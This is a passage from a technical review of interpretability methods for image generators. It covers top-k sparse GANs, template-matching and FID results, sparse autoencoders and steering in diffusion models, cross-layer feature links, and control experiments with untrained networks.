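$$Z_{\tau+1} = Z_\tau + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2} J^\top \big(Y - g(Z_\tau)\big) - Z_\tau\right] + \delta\,\mathcal{E}_\tau$$

Here *J* holds the derivatives of the generated image with respect to *Z*, δ is the step size, σ² is the assumed noise in the pixels, and $\mathcal{E}_\tau$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term in the brackets moves *Z* towards a better reconstruction. The second moves it towards zero, where the Gaussian distribution puts most latent vectors. The added noise turns the search into a form of sampling called Langevin dynamics, so *Z* keeps moving among plausible vectors instead of settling on one.

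A toy generator with one latent number, *g*(*z*) = 2*z*, reconstructs a training value of 4 exactly at *z* = 2. With σ = 1, the bracketed term is 2(4 − 2*z*) − *z*, which is zero at *z* = 1.6, so the samples scatter around 1.6. In the real generator, the derivatives pass only through the units that the top-k step keeps, and this set can change as *Z* changes.

Squared error tends to give blurry images. If the generator can't determine exactly where an eyelash belongs, the average of all the likely positions has the smallest expected error. In the AND-OR paper, Xing and colleagues therefore add a critic, a second convolutional network that gives each image an energy *f*(*Y*). A low energy means a probable image. They train both networks on one objective,

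$$\min_{\Theta}\max_{\Phi}\; H(P_{\text{data}}, P_\Theta) - H(P_{\text{data}}, P_\Phi) + H(P_\Theta, P_\Phi)$$

where Θ and Φ are the weights of the generator and the critic, and *H*(*P*, *Q*) is the average of −log *Q* over samples from *P*. The first term trains the generator to account for the data. The last term rewards it for images to which the critic gives low energy. The critic affects only the last two terms, and its normalising constant, which nobody could compute, appears in both with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is the average energy of generated images minus that of real ones, and the critic learns to make this difference large. Its role is close to that of a GAN's discriminator.

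One round of training has three steps:

1. Generate images from random latent vectors, and update the critic to lower the energy of training images and raise that of generated ones.
2. For each training image, start from the latent vector found in the previous round and run several Langevin steps.
3. Update the generator's weights to reduce the reconstruction error and to lower the energy of its random samples.

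The sparse-coding paper samples images from its energy-based network and uses them as the generator's targets in place of the training images.

All the layers learn together, so the lower kernels can adapt to the upper ones, which they couldn't do if they were frozen. The AND-OR paper doesn't state the step size, the number of Langevin steps or the value of σ. Anyone repeating the work would have to take them from the released code or tune them again.

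### How sparse the generator is

The two papers apply top-k differently. In the sparse-coding paper, top-k selects *K* activations from a whole layer, so a position can keep many activations or none, and most of the *K* can come from a high-contrast region such as the hairline.

The AND-OR paper, which Xing and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2020, uses one rule at the top and another below it. In the 4 by 4 grid, each position keeps the eight largest of its 3,200 channels. In the next three grids, each channel keeps the largest quarter of its positions. The numbers that can survive are:

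| Grid | Rule | Surviving activations, at most | All activations | Average per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8 channels at each position | 128 | 51,200 | 8 of 3,200 |
| 8 × 8 | 16 of 64 positions in each channel | 8,192 | 32,768 | 128 of 512 |
| 16 × 16 | 64 of 256 positions in each channel | 16,384 | 65,536 | 64 of 256 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 of 1,024 positions in each channel | 32,768 | 131,072 | 32 of 128 |

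Of the four grids, only the top one is extremely sparse, with 0.25% of its activations left. The 8 by 8 grid, where Xing and colleagues find the eyes and noses, can keep up to 8,192 activations for an image of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. An ordinary ReLU layer already sets half of its activations to zero if its inputs are equally often positive and negative, in which case top-k would remove only half of the rest.

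The top-k rule for the lower grids also does little to limit which channels an image uses, because it only limits where each channel can be active. Suppose one channel in the 8 by 8 grid draws glasses. In a face without glasses, that channel should be off everywhere, but top-k compares the channel's values only with one another and keeps the 16 largest, however small they are. The channel is off only if the convolution makes all its values negative and the ReLU sets them to zero.

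The abstract of the AND-OR paper describes the result as "sparsely activated and sparsely connected". The connections are sparse only in the sense that most of them carry a zero for a given image. No step in training sets a weight to zero, so all 3 × 3 × 3,200 × 512 weights (about 14.7 million) in the first convolution below the top grid remain available.

Sparse activations make tracing much easier at the top of the hierarchy. After upsampling, a 3 by 3 kernel spans four cells of the 4 by 4 grid, so at most 32 active units contribute to any one result, out of a possible 12,800. One stage further down, a kernel again spans four cells, but each has 128 active channels on average, for a total of 512 contributions. Each stage also has an intermediate convolution with no top-k step. Tracing an eye down to its strokes would therefore require deciding which of several hundred contributions to ignore,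 and the paper gives no rule for that.

### How the AND-OR reading works

Xing and colleagues describe the generator as a grammar. They treat the latent vector as an OR over all possible images, where each choice leads to an object. The object is an AND of the cells in the 4 by 4 grid, because an image needs content at every position. Each cell is an OR over the possible selections of eight channels. A selected cell is then an AND of the cells it affects in the grid below, and the scheme repeats down to the pixels. In their example face, the 8 by 8 grid has OR-nodes for eyes at positions (2, 3) and (2, 6).

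Much of this would be true before training, because any convolutional generator fills every cell of its grid, and an untrained one with the same top-k step also selects eight channels per cell. The ANDs divide the image into squares fixed by the architecture, so a mouth that spans three cells counts as three parts.

The ORs are also looser than in an ordinary grammar, where an eye might be open or closed but not both. Eight channels can be chosen from 3,200 in about 2.7 × 10²³ ways, and the chosen channels add together. In the 8 by 8 grid, a position has 128 active channels on average. The OR would have its usual meaning only if the selections at the eye position, over many faces, fell into a manageable number of groups, such as one for open eyes and another for closed ones. A researcher could test this by recording the active channels at one position for a thousand samples and clustering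 the selections.

The claim about what the patterns depict does depend on training. Xing and colleagues report that the patterns at an eye's position are different kinds of eyes, with no noses or mouths. The same kernels apply everywhere in the grid, so the architecture allows a nose pattern there. But the outline may come from the stored masks, so the earlier check of using another face's masks is needed here too, preferably with a face whose eyes are in a different position.

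### What the pictures showed

The sparse-coding paper trained its generator on 5,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The generator's lower kernels included the folds that run from the nose to the corners of the mouth, as well as the eyes, noses, mouths and chins mentioned earlier. The same method gave recognisable kernels for cars and for brick walls, a texture that has no parts in the way a face does.

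The evidence that the network learns whole objects is much weaker than the abstract suggests. In the results, Xing and colleagues write that the top layer's kernels "have learned some trends" towards combining the parts into a whole face, but they report no measurements of these trends or of anything else. Their results support the claim that the lower layer of a small network learns facial parts, and only hint that the top layer combines them.

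The AND-OR paper used four datasets of 64 by 64 pixel images: 10,000 aligned faces, 78,979 fashion photographs, 16,000 cars and 100,000 bedrooms. Xing and colleagues say they see eyes, noses and mouths in the faces; heads, bodies and arms in the fashion photographs; and windows, pillars, headlights and tyres in the cars. For bedrooms, where the arrangement varies most, they show a tree of patterns but name no parts. In the layers nearest the pixels, all four generators learned similar small strokes and blobs.

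They also trained two generators without top-k, one with the critic and one without, and found no recognisable patterns at the level of parts in either. Training with the critic is therefore not enough by itself to give the same pictures. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better features and how much from making the same features easier to see.

The paper's own explanation is that each activation in a dense generator contributes only a little to the image, so its pattern need not resemble anything. When few activations survive, each has to account for more of the image, and its pattern becomes meaningful. The two-part example in the previous section supports a version of this explanation, which also fits the top grid well, since 128 activations replace 51,200 there.

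This explanation fits the 8 by 8 grid less well. If about half of the dense version's activations are on, it has about 16,384 active where the sparse version has 8,192, and a factor of two seems too small to explain the change from noise to eyes. Perhaps a few of the 8,192 are large and the rest are negligible. The sparsity at the top may also be responsible, since those 128 activations determine everything below them and could force the lower units to work in fixed groups. Training one generator with top-k only at the top and another with top-k only on the 8 by 8 grid would distinguish these explanations. The paper only compares generators that have all the constraints with generators that have none.

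Concentration also doesn't guarantee parts, since Hoyer's sparse coefficients produced whole faces.

### The template-matching score

Xing and colleagues also wanted a number for interpretability. They compared the patterns from the 8 by 8 grid with training images by normalised cross-correlation. For a pattern *t* and an image patch *x* of the same size, this is

$$r(t,x) = \frac{\sum (t-\bar t)(x-\bar x)}{\sqrt{\sum (t-\bar t)^2 \sum (x-\bar x)^2}}$$

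where the bars denote averages over the patch. The score is 1 if the patch is a brighter, darker or higher-contrast copy of the pattern, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. They reasoned that a pattern which contains a real local part should match the images well. The average scores were:

| Dataset | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Fashion | 0.29 | 0.81 |
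| Cars | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Bedrooms | 0.23 | 0.72 |

The gap is large and nearly the same on all four datasets, so the sparse patterns clearly look more like pieces of the training images. But a high score does not show that a pattern is interpretable. A patch copied at random from a training image would score a perfect 1, even if it showed half an ear and some background. A simple boundary between light and dark would also score close to 1, because most photographs contain a clean edge somewhere. The bedroom patterns score 0.72, not far below those from the other datasets, although Xing and colleagues could not name any bedroom parts.

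A low score is just as hard to interpret. If a pattern matches some patch perfectly, adding independent noise with eight times the pattern's variance lowers its score to 1/√9, or 0.33, which is the value for the dense face generator. The dense patterns may therefore contain no eyes, or they may contain eyes obscured by noise that other activations cancel in the finished image.

The measurement also lacks an untrained control. A generator with random weights and the same top-k step would show how much of the 0.83 comes from the architecture and the top-k step alone. Random weights would probably score low, since their patterns are mostly speckle, but a generator with only its lowest layers trained might do quite well. Scores on images held back from training would help check for memorisation, because a network that had memorised pieces of its 10,000 training faces would match those faces best.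 The paper also gives averages without their spread, so the dense generator may have a few very good patterns and many poor ones.

### Image quality

The generator with sparse activations still produced good images, although constraints often make a generator worse. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower values are better. It is computed by passing real and generated images through a trained classifier, taking the mean and covariance of the activations for each set, and calculating the distance between the two sets of statistics.

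Xing and colleagues compared their generator with seven others, and the runner-up on every dataset was WGAN, a GAN with a different measure of the gap between real and generated images. The printed improvements don't all match the printed scores:

| Dataset | WGAN | Sparse generator | Printed difference | Recomputed difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 18.85 | 16.62 | 2.32 | 2.23 | 12% |
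| Fashion | 10.19 | 8.65 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 15% |
| Cars | 31.62 | 28.36 | 2.26 | 3.26 | 10% |
| Bedrooms | 33.81 | 29.70 | 4.11 | 4.11 | 12% |

These look like subtraction or typing errors, and they don't change the ranking. The paper calls the improvement smallest on fashion images and largest on bedrooms, but in relative terms fashion images improve the most.

The table does not isolate the effect of sparsity because none of the seven competitors is the same generator trained in the same way without top-k. Xing and colleagues trained such a network for their pictures of dense patterns but did not include it in the table. The sparse generator also differs from WGAN in architecture and training method, and either could account for a reduction of 10 to 15 per cent. The paper reports no results from repeated runs. It does show that a generator can have top-k sparsity at these settings and still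 compete with the ordinary GANs of its time.

The reconstruction results are similarly ambiguous. The mean squared error per pixel on faces was 0.011, compared with 0.016 for a VAE. But a VAE's encoder estimates the latent vector in a single pass, while Langevin sampling fits it to each image over many steps. That advantage would remain without the sparsity.

### Learned coefficients instead of top-k

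Qian, Xu and colleagues (2021) did run a comparison on a shared architecture, in *Self Sparse Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their aim was more stable training and not interpretability. After each transposed convolution, their Self-Sparse GAN multiplies the feature maps by coefficients that a small extra network computes from the latent vector. If $h_{ijk}$ is the activation of channel *i* at position *j*, *k*, the result is

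$$x_{ijk} = (\alpha_i + \beta_{jk})\, h_{ijk}$$

A ReLU keeps the channel coefficients α and the position coefficients β from being negative, and many of them become exactly zero. An activation is removed only if both of its coefficients are zero. For example, if β is 0 everywhere except around the object, a channel with an α of 0 is active only around the object, while a channel with an α of 0.5 is active across the whole image. Training determines how many coefficients are zero, so the method doesn't need a preset *k*.

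Qian and colleagues compared a GAN with the module to the same GAN without it on seven datasets, using three random seeds for each. The module reduced FID by 4.8 to 21.8 per cent. The drop was small on faces at 64 by 64 pixels, from 15.95 to 15.19, with standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.18. It was much larger on bedrooms at 128 by 128, from 102.16 to 84.78, though both are poor scores.

Removing half of the module changed the results considerably:

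| Version | FID, fashion items at 128 × 128 | FID, STL-10 photographs at 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No sparsity module | 20.41 | 63.88 |
| Channel and position coefficients | 17.67 | 56.23 |
| Channel coefficients only | 21.51 | 60.85 |
| Position coefficients only | 163.71 | 64.87 |

Using only channel coefficients made the feature maps for fashion items too sparse and the images slightly worse. Using only position coefficients forces every channel to be active in the same places, and the generator failed almost completely on fashion items. The effect of sparsity on image quality therefore depends heavily on which activations compete with each other, and the two papers by Xing and colleagues differ in this respect.

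The comparison still doesn't isolate sparsity, because the module also gives every layer direct access to the latent vector. StyleGAN also provides this access, but without setting any coefficients to zero. A version of the module whose coefficients could be small but never zero would separate the two effects. Qian and colleagues report larger improvements on datasets with sparser feature maps, with correlations of 0.62 at the lower resolution and 0.79 at the higher. Each correlation is based on four datasets, so it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

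The most important detail for interpretability is Qian and colleagues' assumption that, after enough training, zero coefficients stay zero and positive ones stay positive. Their feature maps for handwritten digits seemed to settle in this way after 5,000 steps. If the same channels are zero for every image, the network is effectively a smaller dense generator, much like a VAE with unused latent variables. That can make training easier, but it does not encourage the remaining channels to divide an image into parts. Qian and colleagues show the sparse feature maps for digits but do not test whether any correspond to strokes.

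## Finding sparse features in a generator that is already trained

Top-k must be applied while a generator trains. People who inspect a large text-to-image model usually have only the finished weights and can't afford to retrain it. They can instead leave the generator unchanged and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild its activations from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary.

The earlier pair of units that hid the sofas shows what a dictionary can add. With *s* for sofas and *n* for bright parts of the room, their activations at any position are

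$$\begin{pmatrix} s+n \\ n \end{pmatrix} = s\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + n\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

A dictionary made of the two vectors on the right has a coefficient, *s*, that matches sofas, which neither unit does. It also gives a sparser description, because a bright wall activates both units but only one feature. A sparsity constraint therefore favours this dictionary over the original units.

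### One training vector per grid position

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that can produce an image in a single denoising step. The parts of the network they studied have a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 channels. They treated the 1,280 activations at each position as one training vector, so each map yielded 256 vectors and 1.5 million prompts yielded 384 million. These vectors are less varied than 384 million independent samples would be, because neighbouring positions often lie on the same object.

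For a vector *h*, the autoencoder computes

$$s = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+a)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_{\rho} s_\rho f_\rho$$

where $f_\rho$ is the dictionary vector of feature ρ and $s_\rho$ its coefficient. Training adjusts the encoder matrix, the biases *a* and *b*, and the dictionary to reduce the squared difference between *h* and its reconstruction. The aim is the same as in sparse coding, but the encoder computes the coefficients in one pass instead of searching for the best ones.

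All positions share the same weights, so the encoder is in effect a 1 by 1 convolution that takes no input from neighbouring cells. A feature can represent a whole sofa only if the generator has already gathered information about the sofa into each cell. Each cell also contains information about its position. For one of the blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied, a linear classifier could identify the grid position of an input vector with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy. Some of the features they found are active mainly on the right side of the image or along its border.

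In a GAN, a researcher can draw a feature the same way as a single activation, by placing its dictionary vector at one grid position and passing it down through the stored masks. In a diffusion model, this shows only the feature's contribution to one step's prediction, and later steps can change it.

### Choosing the layer and the dictionary

A diffusion U-Net shrinks the noisy image to a coarse grid, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Surkov and colleagues removed the contributions of 11 blocks in this network, one at a time, and looked at how the generated images changed. They kept the four blocks with the largest effects: one shortly before the bottleneck, one in it, and two after it. To find out what each block does, they trained the autoencoders only on what the block adds to its input.

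These blocks are small transformers that sit between the U-Net's convolutions and bring in the text prompt. Their features therefore describe what attention adds to the feature maps and only indirectly show what the convolutional kernels do.

Reconstruction quality can't determine the right number of features or value of *k*, because it keeps improving as either one grows. With a dictionary of 5,120 features, a 16 by 16 map can have up to 2,560 feature activations at *k* = 10 and up to 40,960 at *k* = 160. Surkov and colleagues used *k* = 10 for many of their pictures of features but *k* = 160 for their main comparison with other methods. Good pictures from the *k* = 10 dictionary don't guarantee that the features in the *k* = 160 dictionary are equally clear.

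A dictionary can mostly fail and still give a good reconstruction. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied FLUX.1, a transformer generator with 12 billion parameters. Their first autoencoders could explain over 60 per cent of the variance while more than 99 per cent of the features were dead, because a few directions held most of the variance. If one direction has a variance of 100 and fifty others have a variance of 1 each, a dictionary that misses all fifty can still explain two thirds of the total.

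Shabalin and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to below 30 per cent by whitening the activations: they rotated them to their principal components and divided each component by its standard deviation. Rescaling each channel without the rotation worked about as well and takes little computation, so it is worth trying first.

### Labelling features and steering with them

Each feature has a map of coefficients over the grid, so the methods for labelling units also work for features. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) generated images from 40,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used ready-made software to name and outline the objects. A feature received an object's name if its active region overlapped the outlined area with an IoU above 0.5. Bau and colleagues required only 0.05 for units in a GAN.

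Shabalin and colleagues instead showed a vision-language model the images that activate a feature most strongly, with the active regions painted blue, and asked it to explain the feature. The model then judged whether individual images matched that explanation. Features from a dictionary of 64,000 with *k* = 64 generally scored higher than FLUX.1's own neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. Because the test relies on the strongest activations, it has the weakness of all labels based on top samples.

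The scores also did not reflect a difference that was visible on inspection. A second kind of dictionary, built from stored activation vectors instead of learned vectors, scored about the same as the autoencoder, but its features mostly corresponded to colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's more often corresponded to objects such as hats and faces.

Surkov and colleagues also tested whether prompts that match a feature's label produce images that activate the feature. For each feature in the block before the bottleneck, they generated images from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to its label. On average, the feature was active in at least one part of the image in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent in a random baseline. They did not repeat the test for the other blocks, where the automatic labels were too poor to use.

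Steering means changing a feature's coefficient during generation. To change it from *s* to *s*′, one adds the difference to the activation vector:

$$h' = h + (s' - s)\, f$$

Decoding the edited code would also work, but it would lose whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Adding the vector directly avoids this loss. Switching a feature off means subtracting *s* times its vector, so the amount varies by position. The formula that Tinaz and colleagues print instead subtracts the vector exactly once regardless of *s*, which would push an inactive feature below zero.

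Many text-to-image models complicate steering by running the network twice per step, with and without the prompt. They then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} + \omega\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

If steering shifts both the prompted and unprompted predictions by δ, their difference stays the same and the result moves by δ. If it shifts only the prompted prediction, the result moves by (1 + ω)δ, or 8δ when ω is 7. In one example from Surkov and colleagues, adding a tiger-texture feature to both runs had no visible effect. Adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the unprompted run worked best.

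They also compared features with single neurons, using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny and a pig with big eyes. They moved features from one generation into the other and measured how closely the result matched the new prompt and how much it differed from the original image. They tested nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 pairs for each. Features gave a better trade-off than neurons for every kind except deleting an object. But transplanting whole activation vectors, without a dictionary, was also highly effective. The dictionary's main advantage is that it allows smaller and more selective changes.

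He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, studied U-Nets trained on faces, churches or animals, and took their activations from the bottleneck. After training a sparse autoencoder, they used 1,000 real images per concept to fit a linear map from the coefficients to a shift in the activations that produces, say, a smile. They then steered with the features that had the largest weights in this map. Their score divides the average change in the intended attribute by the average change in the others, as measured by classifiers:

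| Edit | CASL | Best of five editing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 ± 2.32 | 3.36 ± 2.06 |
| Beards | 2.16 ± 1.08 | 2.06 ± 1.54 |
| Young | 1.82 ± 1.12 | 1.69 ± 1.22 |
| Big nose | 1.06 ± 0.61 | 1.04 ± 0.78 |

All four gaps are smaller than the spreads, and only the one for smiling is sizeable. The score also ignores direction, so removing a smile counts as much as adding one. The shift comes from the fitted map, not from the autoencoder's dictionary vectors. The coefficients evidently help find a smile direction, but this doesn't show that any single feature represents a smile.

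### Features across denoising steps

A diffusion model runs the same network at every step, but its activations change as the noise decreases. A dictionary that fits one step may fit another badly, so the researcher also has to choose the steps. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, use a single code for the whole sequence, and the other studies each handle it differently:

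| Study | Generator | Treatment of denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | U-Net, SDXL Turbo | Trained on one-step generation, then reused in longer runs |
| Tinaz and colleagues | U-Net, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Separate dictionaries for the first, middle and last step |
| He and colleagues | U-Nets for faces, churches and animals | One dictionary, with a learned vector for each step added to the input |
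| Yeung and colleagues | U-Net, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One code for a sequence of six steps |
| Shabalin and colleagues | Transformer, FLUX.1 | Mostly trained on one-step generation |

The dictionary that Surkov and colleagues trained on single-step images still explained much of the variance in the four-step process, and in the 20-step process of SDXL, the base model for SDXL Turbo. A separate dictionary for each step fits that step, but the researcher then has to match features across dictionaries.

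Yeung and colleagues avoid this matching by joining the vectors from one grid position at six steps into one long vector. Much of the content persists from step to step, and a plain autoencoder would use its features to represent that content. They therefore fit a linear prediction of each step from the previous one and keep only the prediction errors. Suppose an activation appears at the fourth step and then fades, with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If the prediction multiplies the previous value by 0.9, the errors are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. A single feature tied to the fourth step then accounts for the whole sequence.

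They trained on 50,000 images and tested on 2,500, using 3,840 features, of which an average of 50 were active per sequence. Their dictionary explained 31 per cent of the variance in the remainders, compared with 18 per cent for a plain dictionary, but only 47 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 58 per cent for the plain one. Its features were more closely tied to particular moments. For 59 per cent of its features, at least three fifths of the squared change fell between two neighbouring recorded steps, compared with 37 per cent in the plain dictionary. This measurement did not use the fitted predictions, but the training objective encourages the result.

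Tinaz and colleagues used their dictionaries to find out when a model settles the layout of an image. They used the features active in the bottleneck at the first step to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. The predictions had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished images, although the model's output at that step showed nothing recognisable. Whether this is a good score depends on the size of the objects, because marking the entire image would score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it. The predictions improved very little after the middle step.

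Steering the features showed the same order. In the early steps, steering could move a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the image. In the middle steps, the same intervention distorted the picture, and in one case turned a teacup into a book. Steering a "cartoon" feature changed the composition in the early steps and the style in the middle steps. In the last steps, both interventions changed only small details.

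FLUX.1 has a similar order, although it is a transformer. According to *DifFRACT*, suppressing the features for the word "cat" in the first two of four steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of images, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

This coarse-to-fine order over time is separate from any order of parts and wholes over layers. Noise alone would produce much of the coarse-to-fine order. If the noise is ten times as strong as an object's contrast, averaging over 32 by 32 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.3 times the contrast, so a large shape becomes visible. Averaging over 2 by 2 pixels only reduces the noise to five times the contrast, which still hides a small shape. Any good denoiser therefore has to settle large shapes before small ones, whatever features it has learned.

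The same weights run at every step, so later steps aren't lower layers either. In one example from Tinaz and colleagues, the region assigned to a church excludes its doors and windows by the last step, presumably because they now have features of their own. All these features come from a single block, and the example contains no evidence that one feature produces another, even though a whole appears to have divided into parts.

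Surkov and colleagues found an order over layers within a single step. The block before the bottleneck mainly affected composition, the first block after it added local details, and the next one added colour, texture and style. As in StyleGAN, this order describes what each layer controls. It doesn't show whether the details are parts of anything in the earlier block.

### Measuring links between layers

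One dictionary might have a face feature at the bottleneck, and another an eye feature in a later block. Even if both labels are accurate and steering with either feature works, the eye feature may get its input from a skip connection that bypasses the bottleneck rather than from the face feature. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that such connections are one reason they needed such strong interventions at the bottleneck.

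Sorting features by depth can't rule this out. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a network that encodes images rather than generating them. At layer 24, most features were active on one category or on many unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 features each matched a complete group of categories, such as whales or woodwind instruments. The later features are more abstract, but the study does not measure whether the whale feature receives input from features for particular kinds of whale. Even that link would be an OR rather than an AND, because an orca is a kind of whale, not a part of one.

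*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) gives a simple measure of a link, the derivative of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, multiplied by the earlier one's value. In a convolutional generator, the stored masks would supply the derivative. Let *M* be the matrix that carries activations from the upper layer to the lower one with the masks fixed, $f_i$ the upper feature's dictionary vector, $s_i$ its coefficient, and $e_j$ the encoder weights of the lower feature. The contribution is then

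$$A_{i \to j} = s_i\, e_j^\top M f_i$$

with $f_i$ and $e_j$ each placed at a chosen grid position. The calculation is the same as for a projected pattern, except that it stops at the lower layer's encoder instead of continuing to the pixels. It also has the same limits, so a strong link still needs testing by removal.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a crosscoder as an autoencoder with one sparse code for several layers and separate dictionary vectors to rebuild each layer from that code. It can show which features persist across layers and which change. But sharing one code could be a drawback for studying how parts form wholes. If a face in the upper layer always occurs with eyes, a nose and a mouth in the lower one, the sparsest solution is a single feature that covers all of them, so the code doesn't represent the links between them separately.

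*DifFRACT* measures links between features in an image generator, FLUX.1. It trains transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict a sublayer's output from its input. The transcoders replace the sublayers that process each position separately, because the non-linear functions in those sublayers make it hard to trace one feature's influence on another. The method also fixes the attention pattern at its values for one image, much as stored masks fix the ReLUs. The input to any feature is then exactly the sum of a constant and contributions from earlier features, the prompt, the noisy image and the transcoders' errors.

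The exact sum is too large to read, so the method keeps only the most influential terms. In the resulting graphs for image features, earlier features account for 46 per cent of the input and error terms for 30 per cent. The transcoders cover the first 16 of the network's 57 blocks.

The measured links were of some practical use. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 tends to draw a red one, because features active on the words "stop sign" excite a red feature in the image. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in 56 per cent of 240 images from prompts of this kind. Suppressing three linked features too raised this to 82 per cent. Choosing the three extra features because they were often active together with the red feature gave 77 per cent, which is not significantly different. Much of the benefit was therefore available without measuring links, although this choice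 destroyed the object in 22 per cent of the images, compared with 14 per cent for the linked features.

The main case studies trace how words affect objects and colours, and how one concept suppresses another. They don't test whether a feature for a whole object acts through features for its parts. FLUX.1 also differs from a convolutional generator in ways that matter for a hierarchy. Every layer has the same 1,024 grid positions at the image size used, so upper layers don't work on a coarser grid than lower ones, and attention connects each position to all the others.

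There seems to be no published equivalent for linking sparse dictionaries across the layers of a convolutional U-Net. Surkov and colleagues recommend such techniques for future work on larger models. An ordinary GAN would be easier to start with because it has no skip connections, so everything an upper layer does must pass through the layers below it.

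## Checking visual impressions against controls and human tests

People can usually name what they see in a projected pattern or a set of top samples, but this is weak evidence about the network because people also see faces in clouds. A control repeats the inspection with one factor removed. If the pictures look just as good without that factor, it does not explain them.

| Control | What it removes | What it rules out if its pictures look worse |
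|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the generator | All learning | The architecture and the display rule produce the pictures |
| Random dictionary | The choice of directions | Any direction in the layer would look as good |
| Shuffled images | The arrangement of the content | Colour and contrast statistics are enough |
| Dense network of equal size | The sparsity constraint | Ordinary training gives the same pictures |
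| Repeated training runs | Reliance on one random start | The features are an accident of one run |
| Random set of units on display | The researcher's selection | The figure shows rare exceptions |

Each control addresses only the problem in its own row. A generator could pass the first five controls, and its figure could still look convincing only because a researcher picked the best dozen units.

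### What an untrained generator already draws

The images from an untrained generator are not pure static. In the AND-OR generator, consider two neighbouring cells in one channel, and how strongly their values correlate over many latent vectors. In the 4 by 4 grid, the dense layer gives each cell its own random weights, so the correlation is zero on average. Upsampling then copies each cell into a block. Half of the neighbouring pairs in a row are now copies of the same cell, with a correlation of 1, and the other half keep the old correlation. A convolution with independent random weights of mean zero leaves this average unchanged. If ρ is the average correlation before a stage, it is therefore (1 + ρ)/2 afterwards, and over the four stages it grows as

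$$0 \;\to\; 0.5 \;\to\; 0.75 \;\to\; 0.875 \;\to\; 0.94$$

The ReLUs lower these values somewhat, but the untrained network still produces soft coloured patches, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated. Projected patterns from the upper layers are soft blotches for the same reason, and once the display rule has stretched their contrast, a viewer who expects a face may well see a cheek or a forehead. A sharp eye with an iris would be much harder to explain this way.

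The untrained copy should use the same top-k rule, number of samples and display rule as the trained generator. Its weights can be the random values from which training started, or noise with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The noise option preserves the scale of the trained weights. Both options are worth trying because the scale affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

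Resetting only some of the layers to random weights can help show which layers a projected pattern depends on. The pattern passes only through the layers below its unit, so the layers above can influence it only by changing which masks the sample produces. If an eye pattern from the 8 by 8 grid survives resetting the layers above, it is evidence about the lower layers alone.

### Labels for the features of a random network

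In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the untrained control on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of trained transformers and of copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether the right words were marked in a text. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

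The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest models. Another condition kept the trained weights but replaced every input word with fresh noise each time it occurred, and its scores stayed close to 0.5. The labelling procedure therefore needs some regularity in the input but not a trained network.

The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different words. In the trained networks, the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, most features stayed tied to one word or a few. A feature active on a single word is very easy to label correctly, which may explain much of the overlap in scores.

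Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why a random network has such features. Text may already consist of many rare items, and a random network may preserve this structure. Or the random network may make its activations sparser than its input. They use toy models to show that both explanations are plausible, but do not determine which is correct.

Other researchers have mostly accepted the result but disputed what it means. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several of them consider it valid but partly a product of the automatic labelling. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared a trained GPT-2 with a random one and also reports that features from the random network can get high label scores. However, the random network's features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a new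 start. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

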